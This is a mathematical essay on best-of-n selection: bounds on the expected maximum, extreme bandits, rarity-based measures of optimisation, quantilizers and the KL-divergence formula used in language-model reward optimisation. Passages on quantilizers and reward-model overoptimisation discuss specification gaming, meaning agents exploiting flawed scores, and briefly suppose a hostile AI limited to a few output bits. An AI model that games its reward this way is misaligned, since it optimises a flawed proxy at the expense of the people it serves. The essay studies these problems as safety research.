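The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average winner is the integral of Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, where Q(u) is the score at rank u. The mean μ is the integral of Q(u) over the same range, so the average winner's lead over the mean is the integral of (Q(u) − μ)·(n·u^(n−1) − 1). By the inequality, this integral is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The first factor's size is σ. The second factor's mean square is n²/(2n−1) − 1, which simplifies to (n−1)²/(2n−1), so the lead is at most σ(n−1)/√(2n−1).

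A distribution attains the bound when the two factors are proportional, which means its score at rank u is a constant plus a multiple of u^(n−1). For n = 2 this is a straight line in u, so the distribution is uniform. The uniform distribution therefore gains at least as much from a second draw, relative to its standard deviation, as any other distribution, even though it has the lowest values in the table above.

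For n = 100 the bound is 7.0σ above the mean, compared with 2.5σ for the normal distribution. In the distribution that attains it, about 95% of candidates lie slightly below the mean and within a tenth of a standard deviation of the worst one. The top 1% lie between 5.1σ and 14.1σ above the mean. A hundred draws have a 63% chance of including at least one from this top 1%.

The bound is lower for symmetric distributions. A formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues quote puts it at 1.62σ for ten draws and 5.0σ for 100. A normal distribution gives 1.54σ for ten draws, so in small searches over symmetric scores the normal figure can't be much too low, though it can be too high.

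The gain can be close to zero. Suppose 99% of candidates score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, so the best candidate can be only 0.1σ above the mean, however large n is. If we know only the mean and standard deviation, the average gain at n = 100 could therefore be anywhere from 0.1σ or less to 7.0σ.

No single generator keeps improving at the bound's rate of √(n/2) as n grows. The distribution that attains the bound changes with n, and the one for n = 100 has a ceiling of 14.1σ that larger searches can't pass. For any single distribution with finite variance, the average maximum grows more slowly than √n, as Peter Downey showed in 1990. Correa and Romero (2021), in *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum*, give a simpler proof of the related result that for scores with a finite mean, the average maximum grows more slowly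 than n. Draw number k+1 adds the integral of F(x)^k·(1−F(x)) over all x to the average maximum. This amount shrinks to zero as k grows, so the average gain per draw does too. Correa and Romero also prove that this result can't be strengthened in general, because for any growth rate slower than n, there is a distribution with a finite mean whose average maximum keeps up with it.

### Choosing which generator to sample

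A generator with a heavier tail can overtake another even if its mean and standard deviation are both lower. For example, a Pareto generator with α = 3 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, both lower than those of a normal generator with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The best of 100 draws averages 6.3 for the Pareto generator and 7.5 for the normal one. At 200 draws the averages are 7.9 and 7.7, and at 1,000 draws they are 13.5 and 8.2. In general, the generator with the heaviest tail has the highest expected maximum once n is large enough, whatever its mean.

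But a searcher rarely knows which generator that is. In *Extreme bandits*, first presented at a conference in 2014, Carpentier and Valko (2026) study how to find out while searching. In an ordinary bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, sees only the payout of the chosen one and wants the highest total. In an extreme bandit problem, only the single highest payout counts. Carpentier and Valko measure success by *extreme regret*, which is the expected maximum from taking all n draws from the best machine minus the expected maximum that the algorithm achieves.

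Carpentier and Valko assume that each source's chance of exceeding x is close to C·x^(−α) for large x, with α above 1. The expected best of n draws is then about Γ(1−1/α)·(C·n)^(1/α). Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, samples every source a minimum number of times and estimates its C and α. It then calculates the upper end of the uncertainty range for this formula's value for each source, and draws from the source where that is highest. They prove that the algorithm's regret becomes negligible relative to the best achievable maximum as n grows. The guarantee is tighter when the best source's tail is heavier, because such a source is easier to recognise.

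The experiments compared ExtremeHunter with UCB, a standard algorithm that looks for the highest mean, and with ThresholdAscent, an earlier method for finding maxima. In the first simulation, the three sources were exact Pareto distributions with exponents 5, 1.1 and 2. The source with the heaviest tail also had the highest mean, and UCB found it sooner than ExtremeHunter did. In the second simulation, one source returned 0 in 80% of draws and a Pareto value with exponent 1.1 in the rest. Its mean was 2.2, lower than the mean of 3 for another source with exponent 1.5. UCB settled on the source with the higher mean and did worst, while ExtremeHunter did best. ExtremeHunter also did best at finding the largest burst of activity in recorded network traffic from five laptops.

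The second simulation also shows a weakness in using the expected maximum as the goal. The heavier source has the higher expected maximum from three draws on, but mainly because of rare, enormous values. Its median best draw overtakes the lighter source's only at about 290 draws. A searcher who will run one search of 50 draws, and who doesn't value an enormous score more than a large one, is better off with the lighter tail. Even for large searches, a heavy tail is attractive only if the score measures what the searcher wants, as a later section discusses.

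### Why a modest sample cannot settle the type of tail

The three families describe scores far out in the tail, where a small sample has few or no observations. Suppose a generator's scores are standard normal, except that on average one draw in 1,000 comes from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. A test of 100 draws contains no Pareto draws with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%, and the scores then look normal. The normal formula predicts that the best of 100,000 draws will average 4.4. But that many draws include about 100 from the Pareto distribution, and the best of those averages about 58.

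Even without a hidden component, different tails can look alike over the range that a sample covers. The top 50 of 1,000 draws from the lognormal distribution run roughly from the one-in-20 level to the one-in-1,000 level. Over that range the lognormal tail falls off about as fast, on average, as a Pareto tail with α = 2.7. An exponent estimated from k tail observations has a standard error of about α/√k, here 0.4, so the sample is compatible with a Pareto exponent of 3. But between the one-in-1,000 and one-in-a-million levels, the lognormal falls off like a Pareto tail with α = 4.2. Extending the fitted Pareto tail to a million draws would put the one-in-a-million level at about 280, when it is actually 116.

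Normal scores can mislead in the opposite direction. They have no maximum, but the "penultimate" distributions that Fisher and Tippett compared with the distribution of their maxima do. A statistician who fits the general formula to the winners of many moderate-sized searches may therefore find a maximum score that doesn't exist. Hydrologists have a similar problem with heavy tails. A few decades of annual rainfall maxima can fit a Gumbel distribution well even when the true limit is Fréchet, and the fit then underestimates the largest storms.

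More data helps only if the searcher also makes some assumptions. Carpentier and Valko's algorithm needs to know in advance a minimum rate at which each source's tail settles into a power law. They cite an earlier proof that no statistical test can reliably tell two such rates apart across all the distributions they allow, so the searcher has to get this number from outside the data. Knowing how the score works is sometimes a better guide than more data. If a test is marked out of 100, power-law growth must stop before the score reaches 100, however heavy the tail looks at 60.

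## Counting optimisation by the rarity of the result (from 2008)

The tail of the score distribution affects how much score a larger search gains, but not how much rarer its result becomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a general measure of optimisation based on rarity. A process's *optimisation power*, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random draw would do at least as well as the process did. With eight equally likely outcomes, the best scores 3 bits, and the second-best scores 2 because two of the eight are at least as good. An outcome that only one random draw in a million would match or beat scores 19.9 bits.

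Yudkowsky used a logarithm because most optimised things are so rare that nobody could count the random draws needed to find them. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The number of bits is also meant to be evidence of optimisation, because a 20-bit outcome would have only a one-in-a-million chance of happening without it.

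### What best-of-n scores

A random draw does at least as well as a candidate of rank u with probability 1−u, so the candidate's rarity is −ln(1−u) nats. The rank of a single draw is uniform, so its rarity exceeds t nats with probability e^(−t), which is the exponential distribution with mean 1, however the scores are distributed. The best of n draws has the largest of n such rarities, so its average rarity is the harmonic number H_n from the light-bulb example, or about ln n + 0.58 nats. For 1,000 draws, the average is 7.49 nats, or 10.8 bits. Doubling n from 10 to 20 adds 0.96 bits, and doubling a large n adds almost exactly one bit.

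The figure of 10.8 bits is an average over many searches. The median is 10.5 bits, about 5% of best-of-1,000 searches score below 8.4, and another 5% score above 14.3. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the power of an action as the average over the outcomes it might produce, so that a lucky result doesn't make a method look powerful. Even with this averaging, a single random draw, which involves no selection, scores 1 nat (1.44 bits) rather than zero.

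### Rarity and value

An extra bit can improve the result a lot or hardly at all. When scores are normally distributed, each doubling of n adds about one bit but raises the best score by less than the previous doubling did. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He argued that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human one but is only slightly better.

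Some people who replied thought this was a strength of the measure. Suppose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That gain is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement, not because the optimiser is weak. This seems right, but anyone who wants to know the benefit still has to convert bits into score. A result with b bits has rank 1 − 2^(−b), and the quantile function gives the score at that rank.

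Building value into the measure is difficult. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much someone wants it, but its zero point and units are arbitrary, so a good measure shouldn't change when every utility doubles or rises by 10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring utility upward from the worst outcome. It replaces the probability of doing at least as well with the share of expected utility, under the base distribution, that comes from outcomes at least as good. If eight equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, the best one supplies 7/28 of the total and scores 2 bits.

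The problem is that the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises the score of the best one from 2 bits to almost 3. As the value of the impossible outcome falls, the score tends to Yudkowsky's original count, because the values of the eight real outcomes, measured from the worst one, become almost equal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* mistakenly describes the effect as pushing the score down without limit.

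John Wentworth's version turns the utility function into a target probability distribution in which each unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for the target. But one bit in this version is one unit of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits. Later in 2023, Scott Garrabrant suggested counting the smallest KL divergence between the base distribution and any distribution whose expected utility is at least as high as the optimiser achieves.

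### The choice of base distribution

Suppose a program has to print a whole number, and smaller is better. It prints 0. If numbers can have up to ten digits, this result has 33 bits of optimisation. If they can have up to 20 digits, the same result has 66 bits, although the task is no harder.

In best-of-n search the generator is the base distribution, so the bits are well defined, but they aren't comparable between generators. For example, if two normal generators have standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 3.24, a single draw from the second is on average as good as the best of 1,000 draws from the first. The second generator's median draw has 10.7 bits when measured against the first's distribution and 1 bit when measured against its own.

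Outside such searches, someone has to choose the base distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. One commenter replied that finding this distribution is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but the measure reflects this only if the default includes how hard tacos are to get in each place. Another commenter was bothered that someone who understands how an optimiser works can predict its result, so the result would not seem improbable. The reply was that the probability is calculated as if there were no optimiser, so knowing about the optimiser doesn't change the probability. This answers the second objection but not the first, because someone still has to say what the world would be like without the optimiser.

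### The result and the effort behind it

A lock with 20 switches opens at only one setting. Someone who tries settings at random needs about a million attempts on average. If a display shows how many switches are correct, they can flip each switch in turn, keep the flips that help, and open the lock after at most 21 readings. Both methods find the same one-in-a-million setting, so both score 20 bits.

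Early critics of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials. A comment on Armstrong's post illustrates the problem with two programs. The first solves x + y = z for y by subtraction. The second finds values that make a complicated logical formula true, which no known method can always do quickly. If a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either task, the two programs get the same number of bits, though the second is far more capable.

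Yudkowsky answered that effort depends on who is searching. A program can now play perfect checkers from the opening position, so if optimisation is measured by effort, one could say that checkers needs none. He preferred to treat the impressiveness of a solution as a separate and more complicated quantity.

Critics also pointed out that exhaustive search gets the highest possible score if it has unlimited time. A defender in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* replied that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, and that an exhaustive search given a year would usually achieve nothing. This makes the score well defined, but it leaves an algorithm with no optimisation power of its own. A score of 20 bits therefore means that random search would have needed roughly a million draws, but it doesn't show how the process found its result.

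### Inferring n from a result

In a 2012 forum discussion, a commenter proposed running the calculation backwards, starting from a result and estimating how many random options someone would have had to generate for the best of them to be that good. The winner's rank u has density n·u^(n−1). With u fixed and n varying, this expression is the *likelihood* of n, which measures how well each n accounts for the result. It peaks near n = −1/ln u, which is close to 1/(1−u) when u is near 1.

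If the result has rank 0.99, the likelihood is highest at 99 and 100 draws, which tie. It is about a quarter as high at 10 draws and about 850 times lower at 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 367 draws. A best-of-3 search reaches rank 0.99 or higher about 3% of the time, and a best-of-367 search ends at rank 0.99 or lower 2.5% of the time. One result therefore leaves n uncertain by a factor of more than 100, or about 7 bits.

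Combining results from several searches gives a better estimate of n. If m independent searches of the same size produce winners with ranks u_1, …, u_m, the best estimate of n is m divided by the sum of −ln u_i. Its relative error is about 1/√m, so 100 winners are enough to estimate n to within about 10%.

The likelihood also avoids a weakness in using rarity as evidence. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a world in which every optimiser achieves at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though a random draw does that well only once in 1,024 tries. Best-of-n shows a milder form of this effect. A result with exactly 10 bits has a likelihood of 1 for a single draw and 0.57 for 10,000 draws, so it slightly favours the single draw, because a search of 10,000 would usually have found something better.

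The inferred n is not a safe basis for predicting what further selection would do. Suppose a program always stops at the same solution, which has rank 0.99. Its result resembles that of a best-of-100 search. But the best of 100 runs of this program still has rank 0.99, whereas the best of 100 winners from real best-of-100 searches has an average rank of 0.9999. The 2012 commenter also raised this possibility. If one optimiser resembles a best-of-N search and a second resembles a best-of-M search over the first one's results, the second need not resemble a best-of-NM search over the original options.

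The multiplication also fails if the two stages use different scores. Suppose a hiring committee interviews ten groups of ten applicants and keeps the best interviewee from each group. It then hires whichever of those ten does best on a written test whose marks are unrelated to interview marks. The person hired has been selected as the best of ten on each measure, but not as the best of 100 on either.

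### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used rarity to limit optimisation. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution instead of taking the maximum. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The base distribution could be a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer would then choose profitable trades from those that people sometimes make.

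Suppose each action does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out. A quantilizer chooses only from the top fraction q of actions and makes each of them 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows how much harm each action does. The limit is ten times if q is 0.1 and a hundred times if q is 0.01.

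Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected score. All of the cost might come from a single action, so a rule whose guarantee covers every possible cost can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Within that limit, the expected score is highest when the rule raises the best action to the limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens exactly when it has raised the whole top fraction q.

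Best-of-n has the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, because its density ratio never exceeds n. The quantilizer's density ratio drops from n to zero at the edge of the top fraction, while that of best-of-n falls gradually, as n·u^(n−1), where u is the candidate's quantile.

| | Best of 100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at the top rank | 100 | 100 |
| Density ratio at rank 0.98 | 13.5 | 0 |
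| Chance of a result in the top 1% | 63.4% | 100% |
| Average rank | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Average rarity | 7.5 bits | 8.1 bits |
| Average score, if normal | 2.51σ | 2.67σ |

The quantilizer has the higher average score for the same guarantee, as Taylor's result implies, but using it exactly requires knowing where the top 1% begins. A searcher who knows this threshold can draw until a candidate passes it, which takes 100 draws on average. The searcher in an earlier section who stopped at the first candidate more than 1.94 standard deviations above the mean was therefore a quantilizer with q of about 1/38. Without the threshold, a searcher can draw 1,000 candidates and pick at random from the best ten. Each draw then has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so no outcome becomes more than 1,000/10 = 100 times as likely.

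Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of what the designer wants. If the hidden loss averages k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the expected score and the possible loss. For standard normal scores and k = 0.01, the guarantee is highest, at 1.94, when q ≈ 1/38. These are the same numbers as in the stopping problem, because in the worst case an average hidden loss of k has the same effect as subtracting k for each of the 1/q draws.

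MIRI notes that the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason for the poor behaviour is that each decision can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and these factors multiply. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to ten billion times as likely.

Carey shows that the guarantee also fails if the score can leave out both unlimited harms and unlimited benefits. The average net harm might then be small only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. In that case only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. If the hidden harms have a limit but the hidden benefits don't, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

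Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, quantilizers trained on the best human demonstrations did better by the true measure than agents trained to maximise the flawed score. But quantilization did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that a network trained on a sample of demonstrations only approximates a true quantilizer, so the theory need not hold exactly.

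### A quantilizer as an optimiser with limited output

In 2021 the blogger Itai Bar-Natan argued that a quantilizer with q = 2^(−k) performs as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only k bits, to within a fixed number of bits. Bar-Natan assumed that the base distribution resembles random computer programs, so that a strategy with a k-bit description has a probability of at least roughly 2^(−k).

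1. Take the best strategy that has a k-bit description. It makes up at least a fraction of about 2^(−k) of the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from a top fraction no larger than this must choose that strategy or one at least as good.
2. Now use a fixed pseudo-random generator to produce a numbered list of strategies. About one in 2^k of them belongs to the top fraction 2^(−k), so one should appear within the first few multiples of 2^k entries. Giving its number takes about k bits, so the limited optimiser can do about as well as the quantilizer.

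The second step is a best-of-n search. A ten-bit number is enough to identify the winner from a list of 1,024 candidates. However clever the selector is, it contributes only those ten bits to the result, and the generator supplies the rest.

Bar-Natan concluded that quantilizers are a failure. The argument implies that a quantilizer is another form of making an AI safe by restricting its input and output, an idea that researchers at MIRI had already considered and were generally not satisfied with.

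That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because the equivalence depends on the base distribution. One commenter described people who steer a coffee-making robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 1/4, built on a model of their attempts, should make coffee more reliably than they do. It is roughly equivalent to a very capable AI that can send only two bits, which pick one of four simulated human attempts. Even a hostile AI could do little, since every option is something a person might have done with the joystick. If the base distribution were random motor commands, nearly all the commands would only make the robot twitch. The quantilizer would need a tiny q to make any coffee, and a cost limit of 1/q would then guarantee almost nothing.

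## The KL divergence of best-of-n selection (from 2020)

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single outcome can become. Researchers who work on language models usually track an average instead, the KL divergence of the selected distribution from the base distribution. They mostly score answers with a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so pushing too hard for a high score eventually makes the answers worse. Researchers therefore want to know how far a method has pushed. They also want the language model to keep abilities that the score doesn't measure, and Beirami and colleagues note that a small divergence suggests it has kept them.

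The main alternative to best-of-n is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters until high-scoring answers become likelier. Both the adjusted model and the base model assign a probability to every answer, so anyone can estimate the divergence by sampling answers and averaging the logarithm of the ratio. Best-of-n has no adjusted model to query. The probability that a given answer wins depends on how its score compares with everything else the base model might have written. But when scores are continuous, the divergence depends only on n:

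ln n − (n−1)/n

### From a footnote to a standard axis

This formula appears without proof in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, and tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, with n up to 2,048. When the two methods reached the same average score, people judged the summaries to be about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved the model farther from its starting point. To make that comparison, they needed the formula to calculate the KL divergence for best-of-n.

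In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They stopped the reinforcement learning of their largest model when the KL divergence reached about 12 nats. People preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the starting model 68% of the time, although by the formula this selection moved the distribution by at most 3.17 nats. Part of the advantage of best-of-64 may come from the extra browsing, since 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one.

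In a 2022 post for OpenAI, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao explained the formula to a wider audience. They reported that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence. The formula then became a standard horizontal axis for graphs of how quality changes with optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) adopted it, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses it and calls it the conventional measure of optimisation pressure.

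### The derivation

1. Selection makes a candidate of rank u exactly n·u^(n−1) times as likely. The logarithm of this density ratio is ln n + (n−1)·ln u.
2. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the winners, which is ln n + (n−1) times the average of ln u.
3. The winner's rank is u or less with probability u^n, so −ln u exceeds t with probability e^(−nt). This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so ln u averages −1/n.
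4. Substituting −1/n for the average of ln u gives ln n − (n−1)/n.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution is less than ln n. Picking at random from exactly the top 1/n of the base distribution would give a divergence of ln n, since every candidate there becomes n times as likely. Best-of-n does roughly the same thing, but when n is large, only about 63% of its winners come from the top 1/n. The rest come from lower ranks, where the density ratio is smaller.

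The size of the shortfall follows from step 3. Let E = −n·ln u, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1 for every n. The logarithm of the winner's density ratio is exactly ln n − (1 − 1/n)·E. A winner at the very top has E = 0, so its log ratio is ln n. On average, the log ratio falls short of ln n by (n−1)/n, which is almost one nat when n is large. Some winners fall short by much more, and in a best-of-64 search, about 1.5% of winners come from ranks that selection makes less likely.

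### Three strengths for one n

The previous section measured the same search by the rarity of its result, which averages H_n nats. Together with the cap on the density ratio, this gives three different numbers for each n, all in nats:

| n | Log of the density-ratio cap, ln n | KL divergence | Average rarity, H_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 3.38 |
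| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 4.74 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 7.49 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 11.58 |

For large n, the divergence is about 1 nat below ln n and the average rarity is about 0.58 nats above it, so doubling n adds about 0.69 nats to all three. They differ most, proportionally, when n is small. At n = 4 the average rarity is more than three times the divergence, mainly because a single random draw has an average rarity of 1 nat but a divergence of zero.

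The cap is the right figure for judging the risk of one rare and terrible outcome, because the divergence is an average and can be small even when selection has made a few outcomes almost n times as likely.

None of these numbers measures whether selection improved the answers. If a program ranked answers by an arbitrary code computed from their letters, a best-of-1,000 search would still move the distribution by up to 5.91 nats, but the answers would be no better. Gao and colleagues advise against using the divergence to compare how much optimisation different methods have done, because some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

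### Reading the whole curve from one batch

To see how selection affects true quality, a researcher also needs the average quality of the winner at each n. Measuring this with many separate searches is inefficient, because a hundred best-of-64 searches take 6,400 answers and give only one point on the curve.

Nakano and colleagues found a more efficient method, which draws N answers once and considers every possible group of n answers from the batch. Each group is a valid best-of-n search, so the average quality of the groups' winners is an unbiased estimate of the expected quality of a best-of-n winner.

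There is no need to list the groups. Sort the answers by proxy score, the score that selection uses, and number them from 1 for the worst to N for the best. Answer i wins a group when the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 answers below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then answer i wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) groups. Its weight in the average is therefore

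C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

Suppose a batch has five answers whose true qualities, listed from lowest to highest proxy score, are 2, 5, 4, 9 and 6.

| n | Weights on the five answers | Estimated quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6.0 |

The estimate rises and then falls, because the answer with the highest proxy score is not the best one. With only five answers, this could easily be chance. The estimate at n = 5 depends on a single answer, and in general the estimates are least reliable at the largest values of n, because nearly all the groups there have the same few winners.

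When N is much larger than n, the weight on answer i is close to 1/N times n·u^(n−1), where u = i/N. The factor n·u^(n−1) is the density ratio from which the divergence formula is derived, so the method takes ordinary draws from the base distribution and multiplies the weight of each by its density ratio.

Human judgements of true quality are expensive to collect, so Nakano and colleagues instead used a second reward model, trained on separate data. Its estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate quality at much larger n, because strong enough selection would eventually exploit its flaws too. Aouad and colleagues used the same weights on a much larger scale, with 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, which let them follow the curve up to n = 8,192, a KL divergence of 8.0 nats.

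### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Hilton and Gao stated that the formula requires a distribution in which no single outcome has a positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, because every text a model can write has a positive probability. In 2024, Beirami and colleagues pointed out that many papers had nevertheless treated the formula as exact, and proved that it is an upper bound on the divergence.

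The first example is a model that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher score. A best-of-n search returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2^(−n). As n grows, the probability of returning 1 rises from 1/2 to nearly 1. It can't more than double, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. The value given by the formula keeps growing with n, and at n = 64 it is 3.17 nats, more than four times the true divergence.

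More generally, suppose the highest-scoring outcome has probability ε under the base distribution. Selection can raise that probability to at most 1, a factor of 1/ε, and it multiplies the probability of every other outcome by a smaller factor. The divergence is therefore at most ln(1/ε) for every n. If the best answer has a probability of 1%, the divergence levels off at 4.6 nats, while the formula gives 8.2 nats at 10,000 draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between the formula and the actual divergence grows roughly as ln(nε).

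They also prove that when no two different outcomes have the same score, the gap is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. This limit is four times the expected number of identical pairs in the search. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is too high by at most 0.02 nats at n = 100. At n = 1,000 the limit is 2 nats, which guarantees little. For long answers, exact repeats are usually so unlikely that the formula is very accurate.

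That reassurance fails if different answers can tie. Suppose a program marks solutions as right or wrong, 10% of them pass, and the search breaks ties at random. Even if every solution is a different text with a tiny probability, selection makes each passing solution at most ten times as likely, so the divergence can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. When scores tie, the relevant probability is the total for the tied group, not the probability of any single answer.

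The true divergence can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five possible outputs, in which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, the search nearly always finds the best of the four common outputs but hardly ever finds the rare one. The divergence is then 1.4 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. It stays near 1.4 until n is in the thousands, reaches 5.7 nats at n = 10,000 and levels off at 9.2.

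### Estimating the true divergence

Beirami and colleagues suggest a better estimate, which uses the probability ε that the base model assigned to the winning answer. Let m = (1−ε)^n, the chance that none of the n draws is that answer. The estimate is

m·(ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n) + (1−m)·ln((1−m)/ε)

This is the exact divergence for a base distribution in which the best outcome has probability ε and all other outcomes have continuous scores. The first term covers searches that miss the best outcome, and the second covers searches that find it. When ε is tiny, the expression reduces to the standard formula. For the model that writes 0 or 1, ε is always 1/2, and the results in nats are:

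| n | Standard formula | Improved estimate | True divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.499 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The expression is a proven upper bound if ε is the probability of the best possible outcome. But a searcher doesn't know which outcome that is, so the practical estimate uses the actual winner's probability. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is still an upper bound. They haven't proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests. The estimate never exceeds the standard formula, but it can vary a lot between searches, particularly when only some of them find a rare and excellent outcome.

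They also tested both estimates on Google's Gemma language model with a few hand-picked prompts. On prompts with few plausible answers, such as one asking for the capital of France, the standard formula was clearly too high by n = 20, and the improved estimate was much closer. Earlier papers that used the standard formula therefore, if anything, overstated how far best-of-n had moved the model.

The divergence is simpler for a searcher who keeps drawing until a candidate passes a fixed threshold, which amounts to quantilization. If a fraction w of candidates pass, the divergence is exactly ln(1/w), with or without ties. The searcher may not know w, but Beirami and colleagues give an unbiased estimate that needs only the number of draws. If the search stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1), or zero if M = 1. For example, a search that stops at the tenth draw gives an estimate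 of 2.8 nats. The estimate is unbiased because it includes the term 1/k only when the search makes more than k draws, which happens with probability (1−w)^k. Its expected value is therefore the sum of (1−w)^k/k over all k ≥ 1, which equals ln(1/w).

### A proof from exponential variables

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the upper bound in a way that makes the reason for the gap clearer. The proof starts from the fact that any draw from a score distribution can be generated from an exponential variable with mean 1, with larger values giving higher scores. The rarity measure is based on the same fact.

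1. The highest of n scores comes from the largest of n such exponential variables. The statistician Alfréd Rényi used this representation in 1953.
2. The divergence of the largest of n exponential variables from a single one is ln n − (n−1)/n. These distributions are continuous, so the earlier derivation applies exactly.
3. The exponential variable determines the score, and the score determines the answer, possibly with some added randomness. These steps are the same with and without selection. By the *data processing inequality*, putting two distributions through the same process can't increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the answers is therefore at most ln n − (n−1)/n.

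In the example with two outputs, every exponential value below ln 2 produces a 0 and any value above it produces a 1. A larger n keeps raising the exponential variable, but once it is above ln 2 the output doesn't change. The formula includes this further increase, which isn't part of the true divergence.

The same reasoning also applies to noisy scores. If the score were pure noise, drawn separately for each answer, the winner would be a random answer and the divergence would be zero for every n.

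The bound becomes an equality when the processing loses no information. Mroueh proves this for continuous scores when each score belongs to only one answer, but the second condition is stricter than necessary. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the density ratio n·F^(n−1) for the answers themselves, where F is the fraction of the base distribution scoring no higher than the answer. Selection therefore multiplies the probabilities of answers that share a score by the same factor, so the average logarithm of the ratio is the same for answers as for scores. The KL formula is exact as long as no single score has a positive probability.

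### Other measures of the shift

Mroueh's argument works for any measure that obeys the data processing inequality, and many do. The bounds below are also exact for continuous scores.

| Measure | Bound for best-of-n | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | (1 − 1/n)·n^(−1/(n−1)) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 2(√n − 1)²/(n+1) | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| KL divergence | ln n − (n−1)/n | 1.40 | 3.62 |
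| Rényi divergence of order 2 | ln(n²/(2n−1)) | 1.66 | 3.92 |
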